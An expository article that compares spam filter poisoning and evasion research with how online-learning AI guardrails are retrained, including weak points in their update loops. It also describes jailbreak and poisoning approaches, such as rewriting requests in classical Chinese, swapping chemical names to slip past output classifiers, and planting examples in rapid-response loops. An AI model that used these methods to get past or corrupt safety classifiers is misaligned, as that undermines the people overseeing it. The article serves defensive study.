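# Two decades of spam filter poisoning and its lessons for AI guardrails that learn online

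## How a spam filter learns from its traffic, and where an attacker can reach it

A spam filter is a program that identifies unwanted bulk email, or spam, and keeps it out of the recipient's inbox. Legitimate email is called ham. A filter makes a false positive when it blocks ham and a false negative when it lets spam through.

Early filters followed rules that people wrote by hand. From 2002 onwards, many filters instead learned from mail that somebody had already sorted into spam and ham (legitimate mail). They counted the words in each group, scored new mail by those counts, and updated the counts as more mail arrived. This made spam filters the first widely used security classifiers whose opponents could write part of the training data. Spammers had long practised evasion, which means changing a message so that an existing filter misjudges it. Against a learning filter, they could also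 try poisoning, which means placing data in the training set so that the filter learns something wrong.

AI companies now run a similar classifier called a guardrail, which is separate from the main AI model and blocks requests or answers that break a policy. A guardrail learns online if its operator repeatedly updates it on data from live use, whether after each message or in periodic retraining. The people who send requests then write some of its training data, as spammers do for a spam filter.

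### Why filters began to learn

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing spam-filtering rules before he gave up on them. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that a filter that only looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. He then used a program to count the words in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages and combine the resulting probabilities. That filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. These figures come from Graham's own mailbox, which he also used to train the filter. He thought everyone should train a filter on their own mail.

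Graham later told USENIX, a computing association, that earlier Bayesian filters, which combined word probabilities in roughly this way, had worked badly enough to put people off. His version worked, and sceptics could try it themselves. Two free programs adopted it almost at once. Eric Raymond started Bogofilter on 19 August 2002, and developers from the Python programming language community began SpamBayes the same day, according to *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* by Meyer, a member of the SpamBayes team. SpamAssassin, another free filter, combined a learned component with a large set of hand-written rules.

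Graham's best argument for learning was that spam evolves. When spammers misspell a giveaway word to get past a rule, somebody has to notice and write another rule. A learning filter picks up the misspelling from the next batch of spam, and the misspelling soon counts as stronger evidence than the original word because it hardly ever appears in legitimate mail. Graham also argued that spammers who fully understood the filter would have to make their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, which would limit any sales pitch. This is a good argument about evasion, but it doesn't address spammers who write mail to influence what the filter learns.

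### Once round the loop

*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) describes the learning loop from a single user's side. The filter scores each incoming message using its text, a memory of earlier mail and outside resources such as blocklists, which are shared lists of addresses or domains whose messages mail servers refuse or mark down. Messages classified as ham (legitimate mail) go to the inbox, which the user reads regularly. Those classified as spam go to a quarantine folder, which the user searches occasionally or never. A user who finds a mistake may report it. The report labels the message, which is added to the training set and used to retrain the filter. Some filters update after every message and others only periodically.

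The label is the weak point in this loop, because it can come from a user, an administrator or the filter itself, and the three deserve different amounts of trust. Graham wanted every mail program to have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that each deletion produced a label. SpamBayes required less work from users, because its web page listed recent messages with the "ham" or "spam" box already ticked to match the filter's guess, and they only had to correct the occasional mistake (SpamBayes FAQ, 2009). A user in a hurry would presumably confirm some wrong guesses.

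SpamAssassin could train on clear cases without the user's input. Under the default settings in the SpamAssassin (2010) manual, a message that scored below 0.1 points was used for training as ham. One that scored above 12 was used as spam, provided the headers and the body each contributed at least 3 points. As a sensible precaution, the designers left the learned component's own points out of this score, so the hand-written rules determined its training labels.

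Other filters had no such separation. Bogofilter offered the option of self-training, which means retraining a filter on its own verdicts as if they were correct labels. Its documentation, which a user quoted in the mailing-list thread *junk filtering not automatic*, warned that a misclassified message could cause further errors once the filter had learned from it. Email developers also used the term train-on-everything, though in tests that usually meant training on every message with its correct label. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public contests for search and filtering software, the organisers gave each filter the true label immediately after each verdict (Cormack and Lynam, *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*). In live use, a filter that trains on every message must use its own verdict as the label whenever the user doesn't provide one.

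SpamBayes's developers recommended training only on mistakes and on messages the filter was unsure about. Meyer reported that earlier tests had always favoured this, but it did worse in his own contest entries. A random legitimate message received a higher spam score than a random spam message 0.209% of the time with training on mistakes, compared with 0.172% with training on everything. The entries also differed in how they split up text, so the training method may not explain the difference.

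Large providers also face the problem of missing labels. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) describes how Google's mail service drew its labels from automatic classification and from users who clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Many users rarely or never clicked, and those who did marked only the filter's mistakes. If a new spam campaign gets past the filter, fewer than half its recipients report it, and the provider treats every unreported message as legitimate, then most copies enter the training set as ham. To limit this, Google used rules of thumb when sampling messages. It could not wait for better labels because the content of a determined phishing campaign, such as fraudulent mail that imitates a bank, could change by the hour.

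Honest users also mislabel messages, and Cormack collected several estimates of how often. One researcher who carefully sorted the same 1,900 messages twice disagreed with himself on 3 of them. Users of Microsoft's Hotmail got about 3% wrong. Volunteers who made 357,380 judgments through a website differed from the official answer about 6.75% of the time. An operator who finds wrong labels in the training set therefore cannot conclude that anyone put them there on purpose.

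### How SpamBayes scores a message

Much of the research on poisoning uses SpamBayes, partly because its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. The program splits the headers and body of each message into tokens, which are words or word-like pieces of text. For each token it counts how many training messages of each kind contain it. Let *b* be the share of all training spam that contains the token and *g* the share of all training ham that does. The raw token score is

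*p* = *b* / (*b* + *g*)

and runs from 0, for a token seen only in ham, to 1, for a token seen only in spam. Take a filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a word that appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the ham messages. Because the two piles are equal in size, the score is 2/22, or 0.09, which is fairly strong evidence of ham. The formula compares shares and not raw counts so that a person who receives nine spams for every legitimate message does not see every word drift towards spam.

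Rare words need a correction. A word that has appeared in one spam message and nowhere else has a raw score of 1.0, which is far too confident. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, blends the raw score with a starting assumption:

*f* = (*s* × *x* + *n* × *p*) / (*s* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training messages that contain the word, *x* is the score the filter assumes for a word with no history, and *s* is the weight of that assumption. Robinson suggested starting with *s* = 1 and *x* = 0.5. The example word then moves only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.11, because 22 messages outweigh the assumption. The word from a single spam message drops from 1.0 to 0.75. A sample Bogofilter configuration sets *s* to 0.0178, which would give that word a score of 0.99. The effect of one training message on a new word's score therefore depends partly on the filter's settings.

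To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes at most 150 tokens, those whose scores lie farthest from 0.5, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, which statisticians use to pool the results of separate studies. The program multiplies the *n* token scores together, takes the natural logarithm of the product and multiplies that by −2. It then works out the probability that a chi-square variable with 2*n* degrees of freedom (a standard statistical yardstick) would come out at least as large. Robinson calls this probability *H*. A tiny *H* means that the message contains more ham-like words than chance would explain. The program repeats the calculation with 1 − *f* in place of *f* to get *S*, which is tiny when the message contains too many spam-like words. The message score is

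*I* = (1 + *H* − *S*) / 2

with 0 for certain ham and 1 for certain spam. (The project's own notes, SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, use the letters *H* and *S* the other way round.)

If the example word is the only usable token in a message, the message gets the same score, 0.11. With three such words, the score falls to 0.02. If the message also contains three equally strong spam words, each at 0.89, *H* and *S* are equal and the score is exactly 0.5. Robinson wanted this behaviour for cases such as a friend forwarding a spam message to discuss it. Graham's original formula tended to push scores to one extreme or the other, often even for messages it misclassified.

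The method treats words as independent, which they plainly are not. Robinson defends this by arguing that independence is only a hypothesis that the calculation tries to reject, and that nobody should read the result as a true probability. The method appealed because it matched human sorting better than the rival formulas did in the developers' tests.

The filter classifies each message by comparing its score with two cut-offs. The version that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* treats a score of 0.15 or less as ham, a score above 0.9 as spam, and anything between as "unsure". These cut-offs match the defaults of the Microsoft Outlook plug-in, which Meyer (2004), in *filter settings*, gives as 15 and 90 on a scale of 100. The main SpamBayes package set the lower cut-off at 0.20, and users could change both. The cut-offs are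 not symmetric because the developers feared false positives more than false negatives. Meyer reports that in normal use between 1% and 5% of mail was classed as "unsure", and users typically saw no false positives.

Nelson and colleagues count a legitimate message marked "unsure" as nearly as bad as a false positive, because the user must go and look for it, and a filter that is unsure of everything saves no time. An attacker can therefore do damage by pushing the scores of legitimate messages past 0.15, even if they stay below 0.9.

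### Where an attacker can reach the loop

Every token score in this calculation depends on counts of training messages, so anyone who can add messages to the training set can change the scores. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses three distinctions to classify this attack and others.

The first distinction is between causative attacks, which influence training, and exploratory attacks, which leave the filter unchanged and look for messages it misjudges. The second is between integrity attacks, which cause false negatives, and availability attacks, which usually cause false positives. The third is between targeted attacks, aimed at one particular message, and indiscriminate attacks, aimed at a broad class. The three distinctions are independent, which gives eight combinations, though the authors regard each as a spectrum, especially the third. Their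 examples from email fit in a small table.

| | Spam gets through (integrity) | Legitimate mail suffers (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker influences training (causative)** | Send harmless messages that contain the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the retrained filter passes the campaign | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
| **Attacker leaves training alone (exploratory)** | Disguise or reword spam until the filter passes it | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam run, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

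The paper's example for the top left case is a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", whose words a spammer could rearrange into the innocent "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns the second as ham, it becomes more likely to let the first through.

For both email filters and AI guardrails, the top row is called poisoning and the bottom left is called evasion. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2010 that the known attacks by spammers on deployed filters tended to be evasion. They studied poisoning because it affects only systems that learn and is potentially more harmful. The best-known result of that work is the dictionary attack, which fills spam with a whole dictionary of ordinary words.

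The scheme assumes that the defender has some way to get true labels, which is often not the case with email. An attacker can corrupt the labels by filing false reports through the "spam" and "not spam" buttons. An attacker can also corrupt sender reputation, a score computed from a sender's past behaviour, by building up a good one. Both attacks seem to belong in the causative row because they change what the system learns, even if the attacker never writes an unusual message.

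Poisoning by message requires that the attacker can send emails that the victim will use for training, which Nelson and colleagues call the contamination assumption. They limit the attacker to writing the body of a message, not the headers, and assume that attack messages are always labelled as spam in training. The contamination assumption holds under each of the usual ways of retraining. If the victim trains on all mail, that includes the attack messages. If people label the training set by hand, they include the attack messages and correctly label them as spam. If the victim trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attack is harder because each message must both carry the poison and fool the current filter, but it may be possible. Nelson and colleagues do not consider users who inspect the training data and remove suspicious messages.

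A defender has few ways to keep an attacker's messages out of a spam filter's training data. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, and a filter trained only on mail from trusted senders would have almost no spam to learn from. Freezing the filter would shut the attacker out of training, but the filter would then miss each new spam campaign.

An attacker's influence also depends on how much of the training set they can fill. Barreno and colleagues cite a theoretical bound by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, under which an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction *ε*/(1 + *ε*) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from keeping its error rate below *ε*. For an error rate of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data. The bound describes the worst case, and a spammer who cannot choose labels or headers has less power than it allows. The number of messages needed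 to reach a given share depends on the size of the training set. One percent of a 10,000-message training set is 100 emails, which one person can send in an afternoon. Google's filters classified many millions of messages a day, so 1% of a single day's mail would have been at least tens of thousands of messages.

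## How AI guardrails are retrained on deployment traffic

Most AI guardrails do not learn online. Their makers train them once, on a fixed collection of harmful and harmless requests, and freeze them at release. This leaves them vulnerable to new jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get it past an AI system's safeguards. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard, a free guardrail from Meta, on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and it blocked 72% of them. When they disguised the same requests in three ways that Llama Guard's training had not covered, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. Graham made much the same argument for spam filters that learn, because spammers also kept changing their wording.

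Some guardrails from 2025 and 2026 update from live traffic. An attacker's chances of poisoning them depend on what triggers an update, who supplies the labels, what the update changes and who approves the new version. One of the most detailed accounts of such a system in commercial use comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company.

### Sangfor's update loop

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which has been Sangfor's main way of updating its guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, labels each conversation as harmful or benign and adds a category of harm and a short justification. Before SESG, Sangfor's in-house defence team would find a new attack, annotators would label fresh examples, and engineers would retrain the model. Each threat took from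 a few days to a couple of weeks, and the team could handle three or four a month.

Two kinds of failure prompt an update. One is a new jailbreak technique, such as rewriting a harmful request in classical Chinese. Detecting these automatically is unreliable, so the blue team collects them from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. The other is a category of harm that the guardrail never learned to recognize, in requests whose wording looks ordinary. Customers find most of these. A bank, for example, might notice that the guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling.

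For categories that nobody has reported, SESG computes a novelty score. A separate model turns each conversation into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that conversations with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of a conversation *x* is its average distance from the 10 most similar examples in the training data:

*s*(*x*) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(*x*, *x*ᵢ))

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. SESG keeps a conversation if its score is above the 99th percentile of the training examples' scores, with each example scored against the rest. It groups the kept conversations and sends each group to the blue team once it has at least 30 members. The blue team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

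The 30-member rule filters out isolated unusual requests. It would probably do little against one person who sends many similar requests, so protection against that depends on the people who review the group.

Once the blue team confirms a failure, it writes a description of what counts as harmful and what does not, and attaches at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half benign. For a jailbreak technique, the models derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to requests from a pool of more than 100,000 that the blue team has already labelled. Each rewritten request keeps its original label. For a new category of harm, the models imitate the examples, and every benign request has to be a near miss on the same topic, because otherwise the guardrail could do well in training by blocking the whole topic. For example,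 a question about which betting system suits a dice game might be labelled harmful, and one about how banks detect illegal flows of money might be labelled benign.

This design lets attackers influence the training data less directly than spammers can with a spam filter, which adds the words of their messages straight to its counts. A live request influences a new round of SESG's training only after the blue team has reviewed it and a language model has rewritten or imitated it.

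An automated check compares each label with the blue team's description and sends faulty examples back. SESG then runs each remaining example through the deployed guardrail eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 80% or lower. SESG keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones, sampling easy examples at twice the rate from whichever class, harmful or benign, the guardrail already handles better. It does this because a guardrail tends to err in one direction on an unfamiliar threat, and a training set of only hard examples would be just as one-sided. In Sangfor's tests, the original guardrail caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests but blocked 67% of benign role-play requests.

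Ming and colleagues tested the rebalancing on those two threats. Training on hard examples alone did clearly worse than training on the rebalanced set, but training on the whole batch did about as well, so the main benefit of rebalancing seems to be a smaller training set. The deployed guardrail helps choose the examples but does not label them, so this is not self-training, which Bogofilter's documentation warned about.

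Sangfor then trains a fresh copy of the base model, the general-purpose language model underneath every version of its guardrail, on the data kept from all rounds so far. Ming and colleagues prefer this to adjusting the deployed version because they can drop a bad round without leaving a trace of it in the model. But if nobody notices that a round is bad, its bad examples stay in the collection and every later version is trained on them.

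### When a new version is good enough to release

SESG decides on release by F1, a score that combines two measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of blocked requests that really were harmful. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail blocked. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × *TP* / (2 × *TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of harmful requests that the guardrail blocked, *FP* the number of false positives and *FN* the number of false negatives. The score runs from 0 to 1, and Ming and colleagues multiply it by 100. SESG releases a new version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the round goes back to data generation. Any other version gets an extra stage of training that penalises false negatives more than false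 positives. If the guardrail fails twice on a threat, people take over.

A threshold of 95 allows a fair number of mistakes. Sangfor's gambling test set has 357 harmful and 399 benign requests. A guardrail could pass if it caught every harmful request but blocked 37 benign ones (9%), or if it blocked no benign requests but missed 34 harmful ones. The benign requests in these sets are deliberately difficult, so the error rate on everyday traffic should be much lower, but this score does not measure it. The 5-point allowance is also relative only to the previous version, so small losses could add up over many rounds, though they did not in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues published.

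Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats required an update, and SESG closed 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that write the examples are weak. A round took about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training stage, and needed about 2 hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat.

F1 scores improved, in one case from 22 to 99, but Sangfor built its test sets largely from requests that the deployed guardrail had got wrong, which made low starting scores likely. A fairer test used three published jailbreak methods that Sangfor had not trained on. The final version scored between 92 and 97 on those, but the sets contained only harmful requests, so they could not measure how often it blocked harmless ones.

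Every round still needs a person to confirm the trigger. Ming and colleagues say they deliberately retain this step because it keeps the examples clean and "the loop hard to poison". This is plausible, but neither their experiments nor their appendices test it against an attacker who tries to plant misleading examples. Two hours of review may be enough to spot a crude attempt, but nobody has measured whether it would catch a careful one.

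It is also unclear whether a person approves the finished model. Ming and colleagues say that people act only to confirm a trigger or take over a failed case, but they also mention a "release review" without describing it.

### Systems that update without human review

AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues developed with the toll-road operator Transurban, uses a version of GPT-2, a small and old language model, as its guardrail. The guardrail measures how far each request is from typical safe and unsafe requests in its training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the request counts as unusual and triggers a small update to the model, with no confirmation step.

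Yang and colleagues do not describe any step in which a person labels the request. Their experiments did not need one, because the team made all the update prompts itself, using known jailbreak methods. With those prompts, the guardrail reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, and its F1 on plainly worded requests stayed at about 85.

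A live system would need a way to handle unusual but harmless requests. The published precision and recall imply that the detector also flagged about 33 of the 954 plainly worded prompts in its test, and the experiment left those 33 out of the updates. Legitimate requests usually far outnumber jailbreaks in live traffic, so many of the flagged requests would probably be harmless. A guardrail trained to treat all of them as harmful would start to block legitimate users, even without an attacker.

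Harmful requests can also look ordinary. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on everyday questions containing false claims about which country a territory belongs to. Sangfor's policy prohibits such claims. The detector did not flag the questions as unusual, so the guardrail never updated, and it scored an F1 of 18.80. If it blocked no benign requests, it caught about one harmful request in ten. The test came from the makers of a competing system, but the result follows from AdaptiveGuard's design, because a system that updates only on unusual inputs cannot learn from inputs that look normal.

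*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also automates data collection. It compares each request with a store of known jailbreaks and with summaries of research papers about jailbreaking, and it updates both automatically instead of retraining a model. To find new jailbreaks, it searches a public repository for relevant datasets, ranks them by likes and downloads, and copies prompts from those it selects. It also learns from its own traffic. If a request passes the first check but a second check catches the model's answer, the system adds the request to the store. When the store started empty, this feedback alone raised the detection rate from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

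A dataset with many likes and downloads can still contain wrong labels. In one false positive reported by Chang and colleagues, the system flagged a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because it resembled an entry in a public collection of jailbreak prompts. The part of the entry they quote is a harmless template for planning a trip. There is no sign that anyone planted it, but a doubtful label in somebody else's dataset still caused the guardrail to make a mistake. The overall false positive rate was modest, at 1.6% of 1,000 benign requests. Chang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the system, but those attackers tried evasion, not poisoning.

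*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) retrains a jailbreak detector on its own labels, a method called self-training, and gives the expense of human labels as the reason. GuardrailAgent's feedback is somewhat safer because the label comes from a separate check on the answer, much as SpamAssassin's training labels came from its hand-written rules.

### Reviewed changes and limited updates

Uber relies much more on review. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for the company's customer-facing AI agents. A general-purpose language model reads each request together with plain-language lists of what a particular agent should and should not handle. Staff change the guardrail's behaviour mainly by editing these lists, and they rarely need to change the model.

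New attacks, new product features and confirmed mistakes can start an investigation, but none automatically changes the active lists. A stronger language model classifies unlabelled examples from live traffic without access to the guardrail's decisions. Cases where the two disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, go to independent adjudication. Another program groups the mistakes and drafts new wording, but it cannot change labels or approve its own draft. Before the draft takes effect, it must pass tests, including one on a golden set (a fixed, curated test set), and a human reviewer must approve it.

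Pal and colleagues also limit how many examples any one source can contribute, so that a single actor is less likely to dominate a sample. The published descriptions of SESG, AdaptiveGuard and GuardrailAgent include no such limit.

Editing a list can improve a guardrail considerably. On Uber's own benchmark, which is mostly synthetic messages, one round of edits cut the share of prohibited messages that got through from 9.9% to 4.7%, while the false positive rate stayed at about 3.6%. A reviewer can also read the edited list and see what it now permits, which is much harder with a retrained model.

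*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, a system that restricts how much of the guardrail an update can change. Its router sends each conversation to one or more specialised classifiers. When a new threat appears, developers train another classifier and adjust the router, but keep the existing classifiers frozen. This is meant to stop new training from erasing what the guardrail has already learned. It would presumably also confine any damage from a poisoned batch to the new classifier and the router.

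### What the large AI companies describe

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its guardrails on synthetic data. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a written "constitution" defines harmful and acceptable kinds of content and guides the generation of training examples. Anthropic can respond to a new threat by changing the constitution and generating new data. It also uses large pools of benign requests and answers to keep false positives down.

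*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the guardrail, which Anthropic tested on live traffic in shadow mode, where it judged real conversations without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of them, while the earlier version had refused 0.38%. A user who sends strange requests during such a test changes the measured flag rate but not the training data. Much of the evidence about weaknesses came from people Anthropic had invited to attack its guardrails. They submitted 695,000 queries against the older design and found 13 serious jailbreaks.

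Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere have also studied a faster loop that learns directly from successful attacks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some jailbreaks will always succeed. The developers catch a successful jailbreak afterwards by examining the model's answer. A language model then writes many variants of the jailbreak with other harmful goals, and the developers retrain the guardrail on these variants together with benign requests.

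In the experiments, the guardrail received one example of each of six attack strategies. The best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of modified versions by 93.6%. Much of this reduction came from the variants. About 12% of attacks still succeeded without them, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 attempted variants per strategy.

The variants also give each captured jailbreak a large influence on training, which could help an attacker. Peng and colleagues warned that people who knew how the loop worked might design attacks around it. *Rapid Poison* (2026) has since presented practical poisoning attacks in which the attacker controls only a small fraction of the jailbreaks the loop learns from.

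*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has added probes to its Gemini models in production. A probe is a small classifier that takes the main model's internal activations as input instead of the text. Developers would presumably need to retrain or at least recheck a probe whenever they change the main model, even if the traffic stays the same.

The five update loops with the clearest descriptions compare as follows.

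| System | What triggers an update | Who or what supplies labels | What changes | Who approves release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESG | A new jailbreak technique or category of harm, which a person confirms | The blue team's description and labelled requests, applied by language models | A new model, trained from the base model | Automatic thresholds, perhaps with a human review |
| AdaptiveGuard | An unusual-looking request | No labelling step described | A small set of model parameters | No approval step described |
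| GuardrailAgent | A scheduled search, or a request that only the second check caught | Public datasets and the second check | The store of known jailbreaks and research summaries | Nobody |
| Persona Guardrail | An investigation into attacks, errors or product changes | A stronger model, with independent adjudication | Plain-language lists | A human reviewer, after tests |
| Rapid response | A successful jailbreak that somebody or something catches afterwards | A check of the model's answer | The guardrail model, in the best-performing method | Not part of the experiments |

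### How guardrails differ from email filters

People who report spam usually want the filter to be right, as its operator does, though their reports contain plenty of mistakes. In a chat, the person who sends the request also receives the answer, so they may want the guardrail to fail. A nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses and someone the guardrail is meant to stop could write identical complaints about being blocked. An operator can learn from such a complaint but cannot safely use it as a training label.

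Business customers are better placed than chat users to supply labels. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website has no interest in letting it help people gamble, so the bank's incentives are roughly those of an email recipient, who wants spam blocked. This may be why Sangfor can rely on its customers to point out new categories of harm. None of the five systems in the table treats a chat user's objection to a block as a correct label.

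What counts as harmful also depends on a policy, not on the recipient's taste. Graham could advise everyone to train a filter on their own mail because each person knows which mail they want. A guardrail enforces rules that somebody else wrote, and those rules vary widely. Sangfor's ten categories follow the content regulations of the place where it operates, and include damage to the country's reputation as well as terrorism and self-harm. Uber's guardrail can block a harmless request because it falls outside an agent's job. When Ming and colleagues tested eight freely available guardrails on false territorial claims, all of them scored below 28. The guardrails may not have been designed to block such claims, so the low scores do not necessarily indicate a technical weakness.

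Even capable labellers disagree about what counts as harm. Mo and colleagues asked three language models from different companies to label 32,460 conversations under one set of 15 categories. All three agreed on both the verdict and the categories for only 62% of them, and people settled the rest. An auditor of a guardrail's training data will therefore find many disputed labels that have nothing to do with an attack. A change of policy can also make old labels wrong, and an operator would need to tell these from poisoned ones.

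A guardrail's miss can do more harm than a spam filter's. A spam filter that stops 99 messages in 100 is useful, and the one it misses usually wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, though a phishing message can do far more harm. Some guardrails' misses are similarly minor, such as when a travel assistant writes a poem it should have declined to write. But Anthropic's classifiers are meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a single detailed answer could be serious. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response alone may be inadequate when one harmful answer can directly cause substantial damage, because the method can adapt to an attack only after that attack has succeeded.

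It seems to follow that an attack that lets one kind of request through could be worse for such a guardrail than for a spam filter, even if average accuracy hardly changes. False positives also matter. At the earlier Anthropic system's refusal rate of 0.38%, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 of them. Cunningham and colleagues write that this rate and the amount of computing required limited how widely the company could use the system.

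Finally, a language model processes words in context, whereas SpamBayes gives each token its own score, so an attacker who puts a word into enough training spam can roughly predict the effect on ordinary mail that contains it. Sangfor's harmful and benign gambling requests share much of their vocabulary, but the final guardrail still distinguished them with an F1 of 98. Cunningham and colleagues extended the context by using one classifier to check each answer together with the request behind it. Their older output classifier had checked answers alone, and attackers had evaded it by telling the main model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words.

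An attack that shifts the scores of individual words therefore should not work against these guardrails in its original form. A language model can still learn a misleading pattern, such as treating a style of writing as a sign of harm. Sangfor tries to prevent this by adding harmless requests in classical Chinese to the batch it uses to teach its guardrail to recognise classical Chinese jailbreaks.

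## Evasion by added words, hidden text and repeated probing

A spammer can lower a message's score by removing words that count against it or adding words that count in its favour. Adding is easier because the sales pitch can stay unchanged. Suppose the only usable tokens in a message are three strong spam words, each scoring 0.89. SpamBayes gives that message 0.98, well above its cut-off for spam. If the spammer adds three ham words that score 0.11 each, the message's score falls to 0.50. With seven such words it falls to 0.13, and the filter delivers the message as ham.

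Adding neutral words doesn't help a spammer, because SpamBayes ignores them. The spammer needs words that the target filter has seen mostly in legitimate mail, but normally has no access to that mail. In 2004 and 2005, several researchers measured how well a spammer could do by guessing the words, and how much better by probing, which means sending test messages and finding out which ones the filter lets through.

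### Guessed words

The crudest attack adds random dictionary words to spam. Graham-Cumming tried this in 2004 against POPFile, a free filter he had written, by adding random words to a short spam message. Only 0.04% of the modified copies got through (*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, 2006). Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), found that the average dictionary word made a message look slightly more like spam. By then most email was spam, and much of it already contained random words, so filters had learned to count those words as evidence of spam.

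Wittel and Wu had more success with common English words in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004). They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. They then took a short advertisement for spyware removal that the filter scored as certain spam, and made 1,000 copies, each with different common words added. With 50 added words, SpamBayes marked 984 of the copies "unsure". With 100, it classified 943 as legitimate. Training the filter on the original advertisement helped only a little, and 735 of the copies with 100 added words still passed as legitimate.

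CRM114, another free filter, caught every copy, and its typical spam score rose with the number of common words. CRM114 looks at sequences of words as well as single words, and Wittel and Wu suspected that some of the random sequences resembled spam.

SpamBayes's developers doubted that their filter was so weak. Pitt (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, pointed out that the test message had lost almost all of its headers. In real mail, the headers always record the servers a message passed through, which gives a filter more evidence. In the same mailing-list thread, Meyer also objected to the mixture of public collections used as training mail.

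Meyer then repeated the test with public training mail and got a similar result. SpamBayes classified 781 of 1,000 copies with 100 added words as ham and the rest as "unsure". When he trained the filter on his own mail instead, it classified no copies as ham, even with 400 added words. The padding still had some effect. With 100 added words, about half the copies were "unsure" if he had trained on every message, and 22% if he had trained only on mistakes and unsure messages.

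In Meyer's two tests, the attack worked when the training mail came from strangers and mostly failed when it came from one person's mailbox. Both tests used the same message with the same missing headers, so headers cannot explain the difference.

### Words found by probing

Graham-Cumming's second attack on POPFile used feedback. Each test message contained random words and a remote image, which the recipient's mail program fetched from the sender's server when it displayed the message. Graham-Cumming used these image requests to identify which messages had arrived, and trained a second filter to learn which added words went with successful delivery. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

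Lowd and Meek searched more systematically. They built two filters from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. One was a naive Bayes filter, a relative of SpamBayes that treats words as independent. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts the weights of all its words together to fit the labels. Both add up the weights of the words in a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold.

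Their probing method started with one message that the filter blocked and one that it passed. It changed one into the other a word at a time until the verdict flipped, which gave a message that the filter only just classed as spam. It then tested words by adding each one separately to this message. If the filter let the message through, the word counted as evidence of ham. A slower version also identified the strongest words. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

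| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses, without test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words that probing found | 59 words, after 3,083 test messages | 20 words, after 4,262 test messages |
| Strongest words that probing found | 29 words, after 61,982 test messages | 9 words, after 68,987 test messages |

The best guesses were words much more common in news articles or online discussions than in a public collection of spam. Words that were merely common in English worked much less well, and the attacker would have needed between 845 and 2,110 of them.

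The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter on ordinary mail, but attackers needed far fewer probed words to defeat it. It relied on a few very strong words, which attackers found by probing. An operator who compares filters only on ordinary traffic could therefore choose the one that is easier to evade.

Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of the messages that users had labelled legitimate, though some of those labels were wrong. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable. Operators of real filters usually want far fewer false positives, so their filters might have been even easier to evade.

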